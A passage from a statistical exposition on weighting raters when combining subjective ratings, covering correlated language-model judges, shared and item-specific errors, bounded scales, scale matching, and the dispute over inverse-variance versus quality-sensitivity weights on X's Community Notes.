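The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

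Better weights barely helped. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy raised the result to 72.2%. Weights from the inverse of the correlation matrix closed about a fifth of the gap on another dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on a third dataset. Such instability is expected when the matrix is estimated.

Choosing models from different companies didn't make the errors independent either. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to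 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was less accurate (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). The open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, and the effective number measures only independence, so good weights have to account for accuracy as well.

Hossain and colleagues estimate the correlations from a small set of trusted answers and shrink the resulting matrix to make it more stable. *JudgeMoE* (2026) describes fixed weights based on the covariance of judges' errors on validation data, which give less influence to judges with large or highly correlated errors. These weights performed best among its fixed-weight baselines.

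*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that the best rule for combining yes-or-no judgements is a weighted vote if the judges influence each other's votes in the same way whichever answer is right. Otherwise the best rule also depends on combinations of votes. In the paper's extreme example, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth is, but the judges tend to agree with each other only when the answer is yes. A rule that treats the judges as independent gets no information from these votes, whereas a rule based on how strongly the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

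### Errors that every rater shares

Now let the whole panel make an error $s_j$ on item $j$, so that each rating is $\theta_j + b_i + s_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$. With the rater biases known, and any weights that sum to one, the combined estimate and the residual are

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + s_j + \sum_k u_k\varepsilon_{kj}, \qquad r_{ij} = \varepsilon_{ij} - \sum_k u_k\varepsilon_{kj}$$

The shared error $s_j$ enters the estimate in full, whatever the weights, and cancels from every residual, so no test based on residuals can detect it. If $s_j$ has variance $\omega^2$ and is uncorrelated with the individual noise, the estimation error has variance $\omega^2 + \sum_i u_i^2\sigma_i^2$.

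The shared error also reduces the proportional benefit of weighting. In the standard panel, whose noise variances are 1, 4 and 9, the error variance is 1.56 with equal weights and 0.73 with the best weights, a reduction of 53%. A shared error with a variance of 1 raises these figures to 2.56 and 1.73, so the reduction is only 32%. In a typical laboratory panel of 24, a shared error with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points would reduce the benefit from 13% to about 2%. Adding raters from the same population wouldn't help much, because the variance of the shared error, $\omega^2$, stays the same however many raters there are.

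To detect a shared error, the analyst needs some items whose true values are known. On those items, the average squared error of the combined estimate, minus the variance expected from the raters' individual noise, estimates $\omega^2$. With 20 such items and normal errors, the average squared error has a standard deviation of about 32% of its expected value, so only a substantial shared error would be detectable. The reference items also have to resemble the others, since a panel may share errors when rating pretty scenery but not when rating test patterns. Recruiting raters with different backgrounds can turn an error shared by everyone into one shared by only a group, which shows up in the residuals.

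### Hard items and divisive items

Some items are harder to rate than others. In the experiment in which people unknowingly rated clips several times, Janowski and Pinson found that 93% of the ratings agreed on one very poor clip, but only 31% agreed on a clip that cuts between scenes of different quality. An analyst can combine a rater's noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ with an item factor $\psi_j^2$ by multiplying or by adding:

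$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{ij}) = \sigma_i^2\,\psi_j^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{ij}) = \sigma_i^2 + \psi_j^2$$

*GPM* (2020), a paper on how annotators label data, describes earlier models of both kinds. Janowski and Pinson couldn't tell from their data which kind was right, but they preferred the sum because even the most consistent people had trouble with the hardest clips.

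The best weights depend on whether the variance is a product or a sum. In the product, $\psi_j^2$ is the same for everyone who rates the item, so it cancels and the best weights remain proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. In the sum, a hard item makes the raters' variances proportionally closer, so the best weights are more equal. If $\psi_j^2 = 10$ on some clip, the standard panel's variances become 11, 14 and 19, and the best weights are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.24. On this clip, the weights that are best on easy clips (0.73, 0.18 and 0.08) would give a variance of 6.5, compared with 4.9 for the plain average.

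Even when the item factor cancels from the weights, it complicates the estimation of rater variances. Someone who mostly rates hard items will look noisier than an equally good colleague who rates easy ones. When everyone rates everything this unfairness disappears, but a few hard items can dominate the estimates. With 100 items, the number of equally hard items that would be as informative is about

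$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\psi_j^2\big)^2}{\sum_j\psi_j^4}$$

If ten of the 100 items have 16 times the noise variance of the rest, the effective number of items is about 24, close to the number below which estimated weights no longer beat a plain average in a laboratory panel. Dividing each squared residual by its item's $\psi_j^2$ before averaging restores the lost information, if each item has enough ratings to estimate $\psi_j^2$.

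When an item has few ratings, its features may help predict their variance. In *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings*, Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues (2016) analysed 24,132 ratings of short videos of phone apps running on 370 hardware configurations. For a configuration with features $x_j$, such as the app and the processor speed, their model sets the mean rating to $w'x_j$ and the standard deviation to $\exp(v'x_j)$, and learns $w$ and $v$ from the data. For new configurations, it predicted the variance of ratings far better than a regression with constant variance, and the mean slightly better.

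This model gives each rater a personal probability of rating genuinely, rather than a noise variance. The rater's other ratings are careless and fall near the middle of the scale. A rating far from the mean therefore counts less against a rater when the configuration divides opinion. In tests with simulated careless raters, the model identified them better than each rater's average distance from the other ratings did. A Bayesian version predicted variances better but sometimes identified careless raters less well than the average distance did.

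Predictions of disagreement tend to vary too little between items. The models in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicted higher variances for items on which people disagreed more, but the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often ranked the items by disagreement better than models that predicted the variance directly.

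Viewers may also disagree about divisive items because of taste rather than error. Suppose half the clips in a test show football. The 70% of viewers who like football rate those clips 0.6 points above the panel average, and the other 30% rate them 1.4 points below it. The fitted biases absorb half of each effect, leaving residuals of 0.3 points for fans and 0.7 for everyone else. If ordinary noise has a variance of 0.4, the residual variances in a large panel are 0.49 and 0.89. Inverse-variance weights then give the 70% majority 81% of the influence, which raises the football clips by about 0.2 points relative to the rest. If the goal is to measure the average viewer's opinion, the plain average is right and the weights introduce bias.

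### Scales with ends and steps

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score also limits the variance. For any score $x$ on the scale, $(x-1)(5-x)$ is at least zero. Taking the average over scores with mean $m$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) \le (m-1)(5-m)$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of an item's ratings can be at most 4 when their mean is 3, 0.76 when their mean is 4.8, and zero when their mean is 1 or 5. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) makes the related point that votes can be unbiased at the end of a finite scale only if they have no variance there.

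In practice, the variance often follows the same curve at a lower level. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) describes the "SOS hypothesis" that the variance of an item's ratings is $a(m-1)(5-m)$, with a single $a$ between 0 and 1 for the whole experiment. Janowski and Pinson cite estimates of about 0.04 for image compression, 0.13 to 0.21 for video streaming and 0.27 to 0.59 for delays in web browsing.

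A rater who favours extreme scores can therefore look precise. For example, suppose two people rate clips all worth about 4.5, and their intended scores have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The strict rater aims for 4.0 on average and the generous one for 5.0, but the form records anything above 5 as a 5. Ignoring rounding, this cap leaves the strict rater with 90% of the original noise variance and the generous one with 34%, so inverse-variance weighting gives the generous rater about 2.6 times as much weight.

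The generous rater's scores are less informative than the strict rater's. Half of them are capped at 5, so their average rises by only half a point for each point of real improvement in a clip. After adjusting for this smaller rise, the generous rater should get about three quarters of the strict rater's weight.

In *Modeling Subject Scoring Behaviors in Subjective Experiments*, Tiotsop, Servetti and colleagues (2024) replace the single noise variance with a model of how likely a person is to choose each score. This probability depends on the item, the person's liking for that score and the person's consistency. The resulting noise variance varies from item to item and shrinks towards the ends of the scale, as it did in the four video datasets they examined.

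Their results suggest that this refinement changes the ranking of raters very little in complete laboratory tables. They added six simulated raters with odd habits to a Netflix dataset with 26 real viewers, and the new model's ranking of raters by overall noise correlated at 0.99 with the single-variance model's ranking. The new model is more useful for diagnosis. A simulated rater who inverted the scale and one who mostly answered at random both had very high noise under the single-variance model, but only the inverted scores can be recovered. Simulated raters who mostly used two or three of the five scores looked no noisier than several real viewers, but the new model revealed their habits.

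Rounding to whole numbers adds little bias to ordinary viewers' scores. With a noise standard deviation of 0.65, the average of many rounded scores in the middle of the scale is within 0.001 points of the average before rounding. Rounding can bias the scores of very precise raters much more. If their standard deviation is 0.1, their scores for an item worth 3.4 average about 3.16, because most are rounded down to 3. All such raters share this bias, so it does not show up in the residuals.

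An average treats the steps between a scale's labels as equal, but the step from "good" to "excellent" may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from "poor" to "fair". In *Statistical methods and models based on quality of experience distributions*, Seufert (2020) argues that averages of such ratings can mislead and proposes reporting and modelling their whole distribution.

### Personal rating scales

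People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose the clips' true values are spread evenly from 2 to 4, and one viewer makes every difference between scores 1.5 times as large, including the differences due to noise. The viewer's noise then has a variance of 0.95 instead of 0.42, and the mismatch between their scale and everyone else's adds 0.08. Inverse-variance weights would give this viewer about 40% of a typical rater's weight, although dividing their scores by 1.5 would make them as precise as anyone's.

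Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, proposes converting everyone's ratings to a common scale before averaging. One of the examples is a film website where one user mostly gives scores from 3 to 7 and another gives half of all films a 9 and the other half a 10. A 9 is high praise from one and faint praise from the other. The method has four steps:

1. Find each rating's rank within that person's own ratings.
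2. Build a consensus scale by averaging, across people, the scores they give at each rank.
3. Replace every rating with the consensus score for its rank, and average these for each item.
4. Rank the resulting averages and replace each with the consensus score for its rank.

Suppose three people rate three films:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Eli | 8 | 7 | 6 |
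| Fay | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Plain average | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| After step 3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| After step 4 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |

The lowest scores are 2, 6 and 6, so the bottom of the consensus scale is their average, 4.7. The middle is 6.7 and the top is 8.7. Film C has the highest plain average only because Dana's scores are so widely spread. Eli and Fay both put it last, and it finishes last after matching.

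Raban proves that the method gives exactly the plain average if everyone ranks the items in the same order, so differences of scale affect the result only when people also disagree about the order. Disagreement reduces the spread of the averages, and Step 4, the last step, restores it. For example, if one person in ten reverses the scale and everyone uses the same range, the averages keep only 80% of the true spread, however many people take part.

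Raban first assumes that everyone has rated every item, then extends the proof to tables with gaps. Gaps are risky if people choose what to rate. Someone who watches only excellent films will have good reason to give high scores, and matching would wrongly lower them. The method also treats all raters as equally reliable, and it can amplify noise. If someone alternates between 9 and 10 at random, matching stretches their scores across more of the consensus scale. An analyst could reduce this problem by calculating residuals and weights after matching.

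*AGORA* (2026) jointly estimates how language-model judges use a rating scale with a fixed number of levels and how reliable they are. Each item has an underlying quality, and each judge has its own thresholds between adjacent scores. Each judge also has a slope, which measures how steeply its scores rise with quality and serves as its weight. A judge that gives nearly everything the top score therefore gets little weight, however predictable its scores are. On a five-point scale, this model needs five numbers per judge, while the additive model needs only a bias and a variance. *AGORA* therefore shrinks the weights of uninformative judges towards zero to keep the estimates stable on small sets of items.

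## Community Notes: a large test and a dispute

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on the social network X, publishes all its ratings, so researchers can test weights on tens of millions of them. Two groups did so in 2026 and disagreed. *Auditing the Auditors*, by Alimohammadi, Huang, Borgs and Chayes, proposes inverse-variance weights and reports better predictions. Goyal and colleagues argue that such weights favour the wrong people.

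### How a note gets its score

Contributors write short notes that add context to posts. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which X converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. With a plain average, the larger political camp could push through any note it liked, so X adds a term for viewpoint to the additive model:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + \theta_j + f_i g_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

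Here $\mu$ is the overall level of the ratings and $b_i$, the rater intercept, is the rater's bias towards calling notes helpful. $f_i$ is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and $g_j$ measures how strongly the note appeals to raters at one end of that scale or the other. The product of $f_i$ and $g_j$ is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. X estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking raters about their politics. The note intercept $\theta_j$ corresponds to the true item value. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes it as the helpfulness that raters' viewpoints and leniency don't explain.

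Suppose 70% of raters have a viewpoint of −1, 30% have a viewpoint of +1, and nobody is biased. The whole majority rates one note helpful (1) and the whole minority rates it unhelpful (0), so its average is 0.7. A second note averages 0.7 within each camp. The model fits the first note with an intercept of 0.5 and a viewpoint effect of 0.5 in each direction, and the second with an intercept of 0.7. The first note's intercept is 0.2 lower because the two camps count equally, whatever their size.

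The fit minimises the squared residuals plus a penalty on the size of each parameter, which pulls estimates towards zero when ratings are few. If $d_{ij}$ is a rating minus the overall level, the rater's bias and the viewpoint product, and note $j$ has $n_j$ ratings, then with the other terms held fixed

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\sum_i d_{ij}}{n_j+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each rater's adjusted rating $d_{ij}$ counts equally, which is the feature that both groups want to change. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, X shows a note publicly if its intercept is at least 0.4 and classes it as not helpful if the intercept is below −0.05.

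X announced a pilot of new note scoring in November 2025, after the periods that both groups studied, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A note still needs agreement from raters with diverse perspectives before it appears, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026).

### The two-stage version and its theorem

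Alimohammadi and colleagues apply the two-stage estimate to this model. They prove that as the numbers of raters and notes grow together, the weighted note intercepts converge to the true ones, and that no other positive, finite weights give a smaller limiting variance. The proof ends by minimising $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, as in the one-item problem. Estimated variances work as well as true ones in the limit, because each rater's number of ratings also grows without bound.

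The theorem assumes that people report what they really think, and that their errors average zero, are independent across raters and have a single variance for each rater. It also assumes that every possible rating has the same chance of being observed, regardless of the rater or the note. But contributors choose which notes to rate. In Goyal and colleagues' data, 412,381 people supplied about 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes, or 0.03% of the possible ratings. The average person rated about 109 notes, so for many raters the errors in estimated variance are large enough to matter.

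The analyst must also know the average viewpoint, because the ratings don't determine where the neutral viewpoint lies. If we add a constant $c$ to every rater's $f_i$ and subtract $c\,g_j$ from every note's intercept, the predicted ratings stay the same. In the simpler additive model, moving the zero point shifted all the item values equally, so comparisons between items didn't change. Here it moves the intercepts of left-leaning and right-leaning notes in opposite directions, so it can change which notes pass the threshold. In X's system, the penalties set the neutral point by pulling viewpoints towards zero.

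The model itself also assumes that, apart from noise, everyone's rating rises by the same amount when a note's true value rises. Most of the dispute is about whether that is true.

### The one-week-ahead test

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted fits on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, with starting values from earlier 2023 ratings. Each week they fitted both versions to the ratings so far and predicted the following week's. With weights, the mean absolute residual was 5.73% lower on average, and the median absolute residual was 27.99% lower.

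The mean squared error could have risen even though the median and mean absolute errors fell. Suppose six of ten predictions miss by 0.2 and the other four by 0.6. If weighting cuts the small misses to 0.144 and raises the large ones to 0.632, the median falls by 28% and the mean by nearly 6%, but the mean squared error rises by 2.5%. This pattern is plausible because weighting reduces the influence of erratic raters, whose ratings already produce the largest misses. The paper defines the mean squared error for this test but gives no figures for it.

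The gap between the mean and the median suggests that the improvement is concentrated among ratings that were already easy to predict. One possible reason is that the published algorithm uses the same penalty $\lambda$ in both stages, although the weights change how strong it is relative to the squared residuals. If every rater had a residual variance of 0.1, every weight would be 10. The second fit would treat all raters equally, as the first did, but its penalty would be only a tenth as strong. Its predictions would differ, and might be better, for reasons unrelated to differences in raters' precision. Rescaling the weights to average one would prevent this, but the algorithm does not rescale them.

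The same thing happens for each rater. When a predictable rater gets a large weight, the penalty has less effect on that rater's bias and viewpoint, so the model predicts their next rating more closely even if no note intercept has improved. The second fit also starts from the first fit's solution, so it gets some extra optimisation.

The algorithm in the appendix replaces any variance below 0.0001 with 0.0001, which caps the weights at 10,000. The unweighted model's mean squared residual was about 0.11 in the months after October 2022, so a rater at the floor would count as much as roughly 1,000 typical raters. The floor prevents division by zero, but one person could still dominate the result.

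The algorithm also drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. A rater with ten ratings has about eight degrees of freedom left after the model fits their bias and viewpoint. If every rater had only eight, the earlier large-panel formula would put the variance of the combined score 50% above its minimum. On a note with five ratings, fitting the note's intercept and viewpoint absorbs about 40% of the noise, ignoring the penalties. This favours people who rate obscure notes. The algorithm corrects for neither problem, so limiting the weights and adjusting the degrees of freedom might improve its results.

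### Whether a dissenter keeps influence

Alimohammadi and colleagues are concerned with contributors' incentives as well as accuracy. In September 2022 X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to guess the outcome instead of reporting their own view.

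The data fit this account. After 1 October 2022, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after that date, the correlation between the viewpoint product and the actual ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. These are before-and-after comparisons, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so Rating Impact may not be the only cause.

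Inverse-variance weights would treat a consistent dissenter better than Rating Impact does. If a minority rater disagrees with the majority on every political note, Rating Impact would penalise each disagreement. The viewpoint product predicts these disagreements, so they add nothing to the rater's residuals, and inverse-variance weighting would keep the rater at full weight if their remaining errors are small.

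That protection covers only disagreement that the model can predict. Suppose another contributor cares about sources and rates well-sourced notes 0.3 higher, and badly sourced ones 0.3 lower, than their viewpoint implies. The single viewpoint scale doesn't capture this habit, so it adds 0.09 to the contributor's residual variance. If their ordinary noise variance is 0.08, their weight falls by more than half, although they are just as consistent as the political dissenter.

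The weights don't remove the reward for conformity either. A residual is the gap between a rating and a prediction that includes the note's intercept, which comes mostly from other people's ratings. A rater who could guess that prediction and copy it would have tiny residuals and a very large weight. The weights therefore depend on agreement with others once viewpoint and bias are accounted for, although Alimohammadi and colleagues describe them as depending on internal consistency instead. In the appendix, they are more cautious and note that the theorem doesn't show that the weights would make people report honestly.

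### Predictable raters and informative raters

Goyal and colleagues object that a small residual shows only that the model can predict a rater. A partisan who rates notes only by which side they favour is easy to predict. So is someone who marks everything helpful, because their bias term accounts for nearly all their ratings. A thoughtful rater whose politics don't fit on one scale is harder to predict, so their ratings count for less.

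To check this, they calculated an inverse-variance weight for each rater from the unweighted fit, after adjusting for how much each note's residuals varied. The weights were much higher for raters whose viewpoints were further from the centre.

Part of that rise would happen even if extreme raters were no more careful than anyone else, because the model's predictions for them are more often near the ends of the scale, where there is little room for noise.

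The case of the constant rater can be worked out exactly. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true note values, and let $\rho_i$ be the amount by which rater $i$'s score rises when a note's value rises by one. The additive model assumes that $\rho_i$ is 1 for everyone. If the model has estimated the note values accurately and they are unrelated to the notes' political slant, the rater's residual variance is

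$$v_i = \sigma_i^2 + (1-\rho_i)^2\,\tau^2$$

For an honest rater with $\rho_i=1$, this is the noise variance. For a rater who always gives the same score, it is $\tau^2$, as with the video clips. That rater gets more weight than an honest one whenever the variance of the notes' values is smaller than the honest rater's noise variance.

This condition is easy to meet on Community Notes. Goyal and colleagues' unweighted model had a mean squared error of 0.082 on held-out ratings, a rough estimate of a typical rater's noise variance. If note values were spread evenly over a range as wide as the whole rating scale, their variance would be 1/12, or about 0.083, and a constant rater would get about the same weight as a typical one. If the values were spread evenly between the two cut-offs of −0.05 and 0.4, their variance would be 0.017, and a constant rater would get nearly five times the typical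 weight.

Partisans get less weight than constant raters because their residual variance is $\sigma_i^2+\tau^2$. The additive model does reduce their weight for ignoring quality, but only slightly when $\tau^2$ is small. Inverse-variance weights correctly give little influence to people who answer at random, since flipping a coin between 0 and 1 produces a noise variance of 0.25 on its own.

Goyal and colleagues accept that ideologically extreme raters are useful if they also attend to quality. Their diagnostic shows which raters would gain weight, but they did not refit the model with those weights, so it doesn't show that the resulting note scores would be worse.

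### A sensitivity for each rater

Their alternative is to estimate $\rho_i$, which they call quality sensitivity, and to assume that everyone has the same noise variance:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + \rho_i\theta_j + f_i g_j + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \rho_i \ge 0$$

The fit alternates between two steps. With the sensitivities fixed, it estimates everything else. With everything else fixed, it estimates each rater's sensitivity as the slope of their adjusted ratings on the notes' estimated values:

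$$\hat\rho_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}\hat\theta_j+\lambda}{\sum_j\hat\theta_j^2+\lambda}\right)$$

The penalty pulls the slope towards 1, so newcomers start with ordinary influence. Ignoring the joint estimation of a note's value and its political slant, the note's value becomes

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\sum_i\hat\rho_i d_{ij}}{\sum_i\hat\rho_i^2+\lambda}$$

A constant rater, a pure partisan and a coin-flipper all have a true slope of zero. Their estimated slopes are low but usually above zero because of the penalty.

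Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to ratings of notes on political posts from May to October 2024. Most raters' influence changed little. The median sensitivity was 1.01 and 80% of raters had sensitivities between 0.79 and 1.21, though the lowest 1% were below 0.48. Sensitivity was nearly unrelated to extremity (rank correlation −0.075).

The differences between raters are real, at least for active ones. Slopes calculated from two random halves of each rater's ratings correlated at 0.89 for raters with 500 or more ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

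A slope, like a residual, measures agreement with a consensus. An expert who spots a flaw that everyone else has missed will therefore appear to have low sensitivity. Goyal and colleagues reply that the expert's sensitivity will recover if later raters come to agree. They also acknowledge that someone could rate honestly for a while to build up influence and then use it on a few targets.

### What the sensitivity model achieved

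In the prediction test, Goyal and colleagues hid a random fifth of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. The sensitivity model lowered the mean squared error from 0.082 to 0.079 (2.6%) and did better in all ten random splits. Adding a second viewpoint scale to the original model lowered the error more, to 0.071. This supports the claim that a single scale leaves some political disagreement in the residuals, where inverse-variance weighting would treat it as noise. Modelling sensitivity still helped with the second scale included, reducing the error by a further 2.2%.

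Goyal and colleagues also measured how quickly note scores settle, which matters in practice. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that posts get about 50% fewer reposts when a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appears after about 48. For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, Goyal and colleagues estimated each note's value from random samples of 10 to 160 ratings and compared those estimates with the same model's estimate after most of the ratings had arrived. The sensitivity model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the original model's accuracy.

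As they point out, each model was judged against its own later fit, so a model that moved quickly to a wrong answer would score well. The reported saving is also larger than their formula predicts. The formula gives a gain from sensitivity weights of $\mathrm{Var}(\rho_i)/\bar\rho^{\,2}$, which is only 3% or 4% with the fitted sensitivities. The penalty narrows the spread of those sensitivities, but even the raw slopes, after a rough correction for chance, imply a gain of only about 10%. The formula treats viewpoints as known, so it need not match the experiment exactly. Still, much of the reported saving may reflect the steadiness of each model's successive fits rather than their accuracy.

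Synthetic ratings avoid this problem because the true note values are known. Goyal and colleagues kept the real pattern of who rated what and generated new ratings of 0 or 1. Good raters had a sensitivity of 1. Bad raters had a sensitivity of 0 and were a mixture of partisans, random raters and those who always gave the same answer. The errors below are mean squared errors, computed after standardising both the true and the estimated values.

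| Share of bad raters | Original model | Sensitivity model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.107 | 0.101 | 6% |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.143 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 | 37% |

The first row is surprising because the formula predicts no gain when all raters have the same sensitivity. But the simulated raters differed in noise, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.4. When ratings can only be 0 or 1, noise also makes a rater respond less sharply to a note's value. Near the point where a rater is undecided, the chance of a "helpful" rating rises by about $0.4/\sigma_i$ per unit of note value, so it rises four times as fast for the most precise raters as for the noisiest. So the fitted sensitivities probably measured noise as well.

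The model also resisted manipulation better. When the researchers replaced the real ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 people with partisan, random or constant ones, those raters' average sensitivity fell to between about 0.48 and 0.62. In simulated campaigns by groups of raters against notes from the other side, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than in the original model. The protection was only partial because those attackers had built up ordinary records before the campaign.

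### Combining sensitivity and noise

Now let raters differ in both respects. After removing bias and viewpoint, an adjusted rating is $d_{ij}=\rho_i\theta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$, with noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. Multiply each one by a number $a_i$ and add them up. The sum is an unbiased estimate of $\theta_j$ if $\sum_i a_i\rho_i=1$, and with independent errors its variance is $\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Minimising the variance under that constraint gives $2a_i\sigma_i^2=\lambda\rho_i$, where $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. The best multiplier is therefore proportional to $\rho_i/\sigma_i^2$, and

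$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\sum_i (\rho_i/\sigma_i^2)\,d_{ij}}{\sum_i \rho_i^2/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)=\frac{1}{\sum_i\rho_i^2/\sigma_i^2}$$

The multipliers reduce to the $1/\sigma_i^2$ of Alimohammadi and colleagues if all raters are equally sensitive, and to the $\rho_i$ of Goyal and colleagues if all raters are equally noisy. The best weight depends on both noise and sensitivity, and each method accounts for only one of them.

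A small example shows what each method misses. Suppose note values have a variance of 0.04. A careful rater and an erratic rater both have a sensitivity of 1, with noise variances of 0.04 and 0.08. A partisan rater ignores quality, and so has a sensitivity of 0, but has a noise variance of only 0.02. The additive model would give the partisan a residual variance of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, making the partisan look more reliable than the erratic rater, whose residual variance is 0.08. The table gives each rater's share of the total weight and the variance of the estimated note value. Including the partisan shrinks the differences between the estimates for different notes, so the variances are for estimates rescaled to the true scale.

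| Multipliers | Careful | Erratic | Partisan | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| Inverse residual variance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Sensitivity over noise variance | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.027 |

Inverse-variance weights favour the careful rater over the erratic one but keep the partisan. Sensitivity weights remove the partisan, but they treat the careful and erratic raters alike. Each method alone reduces the variance by about 13% or 14%, and combining them reduces it by 24%. With other mixtures of raters, either method could clearly outperform the other.

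The compression would do more harm on Community Notes than it does here. Constant raters and partisans shrink all the differences equally when the same people rate everything, so they don't change the order of the notes. But different people rate each note on Community Notes, so the intercept of a note that attracts many constant raters shrinks more than others. X also compares each intercept with a fixed threshold, so shrinkage alone can keep a good note hidden.

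To estimate the combined weights, an analyst could fit the sensitivity model and average each rater's squared residuals to get a noise variance. But this would give too much weight to constant raters, who rate every note the same. The penalty keeps their estimated sensitivity above zero, and their residual variance is $\hat\rho_i^2\tau^2$. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and note values as in the example, that variance is 0.01, so their multiplier would be 0.5/0.01 = 50, twice the careful rater's 25. The analyst would have to remove constant raters first or shrink the noise variances strongly towards a typical value.

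Neither group fitted this combined model or tested the other's method. Goyal and colleagues calculated inverse-variance weights only to see which raters would get the weight, and did not use them in the prediction, speed and synthetic tests. Alimohammadi and colleagues did not estimate sensitivities. The methods can't be ranked by their reported improvements, because one group measured absolute errors in predictions a week ahead, while the other measured squared errors on randomly hidden ratings from a different period. Goyal and colleagues' synthetic data would suit a direct comparison, since its raters differ in both noise and sensitivity. If the simulated form had recorded ratings without rounding them to 0 or 1, correct inverse-variance weights would have cut the variance by 43% even with no bad raters.

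## Testing whether the weights improved the estimates

Both groups that worked on Community Notes reported better predictions, but weights are meant to improve the estimates of item values, and nobody knows the true values. An analyst therefore has to test the estimates indirectly, by checking how well the model predicts held-out ratings, by running simulations where the true item values are known, or by comparing the estimates with an outside measure where one exists.

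### Holding out ratings

The analyst hides some of the ratings, fits the weighted and unweighted models to the rest, and compares their predictions for the hidden ones. On the ratings used in the fit, each method always does best on the error it minimises, which is the unweighted squared error for ordinary least squares and the weighted squared error for weighted least squares, so comparing them there wouldn't show which estimates are better. Errors on those ratings also understate the errors on new ones. For Community Notes in the three months before October 2022, *Auditing the Auditors* reports a mean squared error of 0.049 on ratings used in the fit and 0.093 on the following week's ratings.

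The hidden ratings must not influence the weights either. If Ana happens to agree with the panel on the hidden clips, her weight calculated from the full table will be too large, and the weighted fit will predict those clips better than it should. The hidden ratings also must not influence the choice of variance floor, amount of shrinkage or number of rounds of reweighting. An analyst who tries five floors and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden ratings needs another set of ratings for the final comparison.

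The weighted and unweighted fits should also both subtract rater biases. If only the weighted fit does, any improvement from the subtraction will be wrongly attributed to the weights. A useful control is to shuffle the weights among the raters and fit again. If the shuffled weights improve the predictions as much as the real ones, the improvement doesn't come from giving more precise raters more weight.

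The analyst can hide ratings at random or hide all those made after a certain date. According to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), random splits are appropriate if people's preferences are long-term and mostly static. A laboratory panel that rates everything in one afternoon reasonably fits that description. Random splits also allow cross-validation, which divides the ratings into parts and hides each part in turn. *Recommender Systems* (2023) gives five or ten as the typical number of parts.

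A website that will use this month's weights on next month's ratings should test them on later ratings that were left out of the fit. Suppose a contributor was careful until June and careless afterwards. A random split puts some of the careless ratings into the fit, which lowers the contributor's weight before the test. In actual use, the weight would still reflect the careful months. Researchers often ignore this problem. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) examined 85 papers on recommender systems and found that 53.7% used random splits and 12.3% split the data at a point in time.

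### Which error to measure

Mean squared error is the best default because the noise in a hidden rating cancels when we subtract one fit's error from the other's, as long as that noise is independent of the ratings in the fit. The difference that remains is exactly the difference in how well the two fits estimate the item value and bias together.

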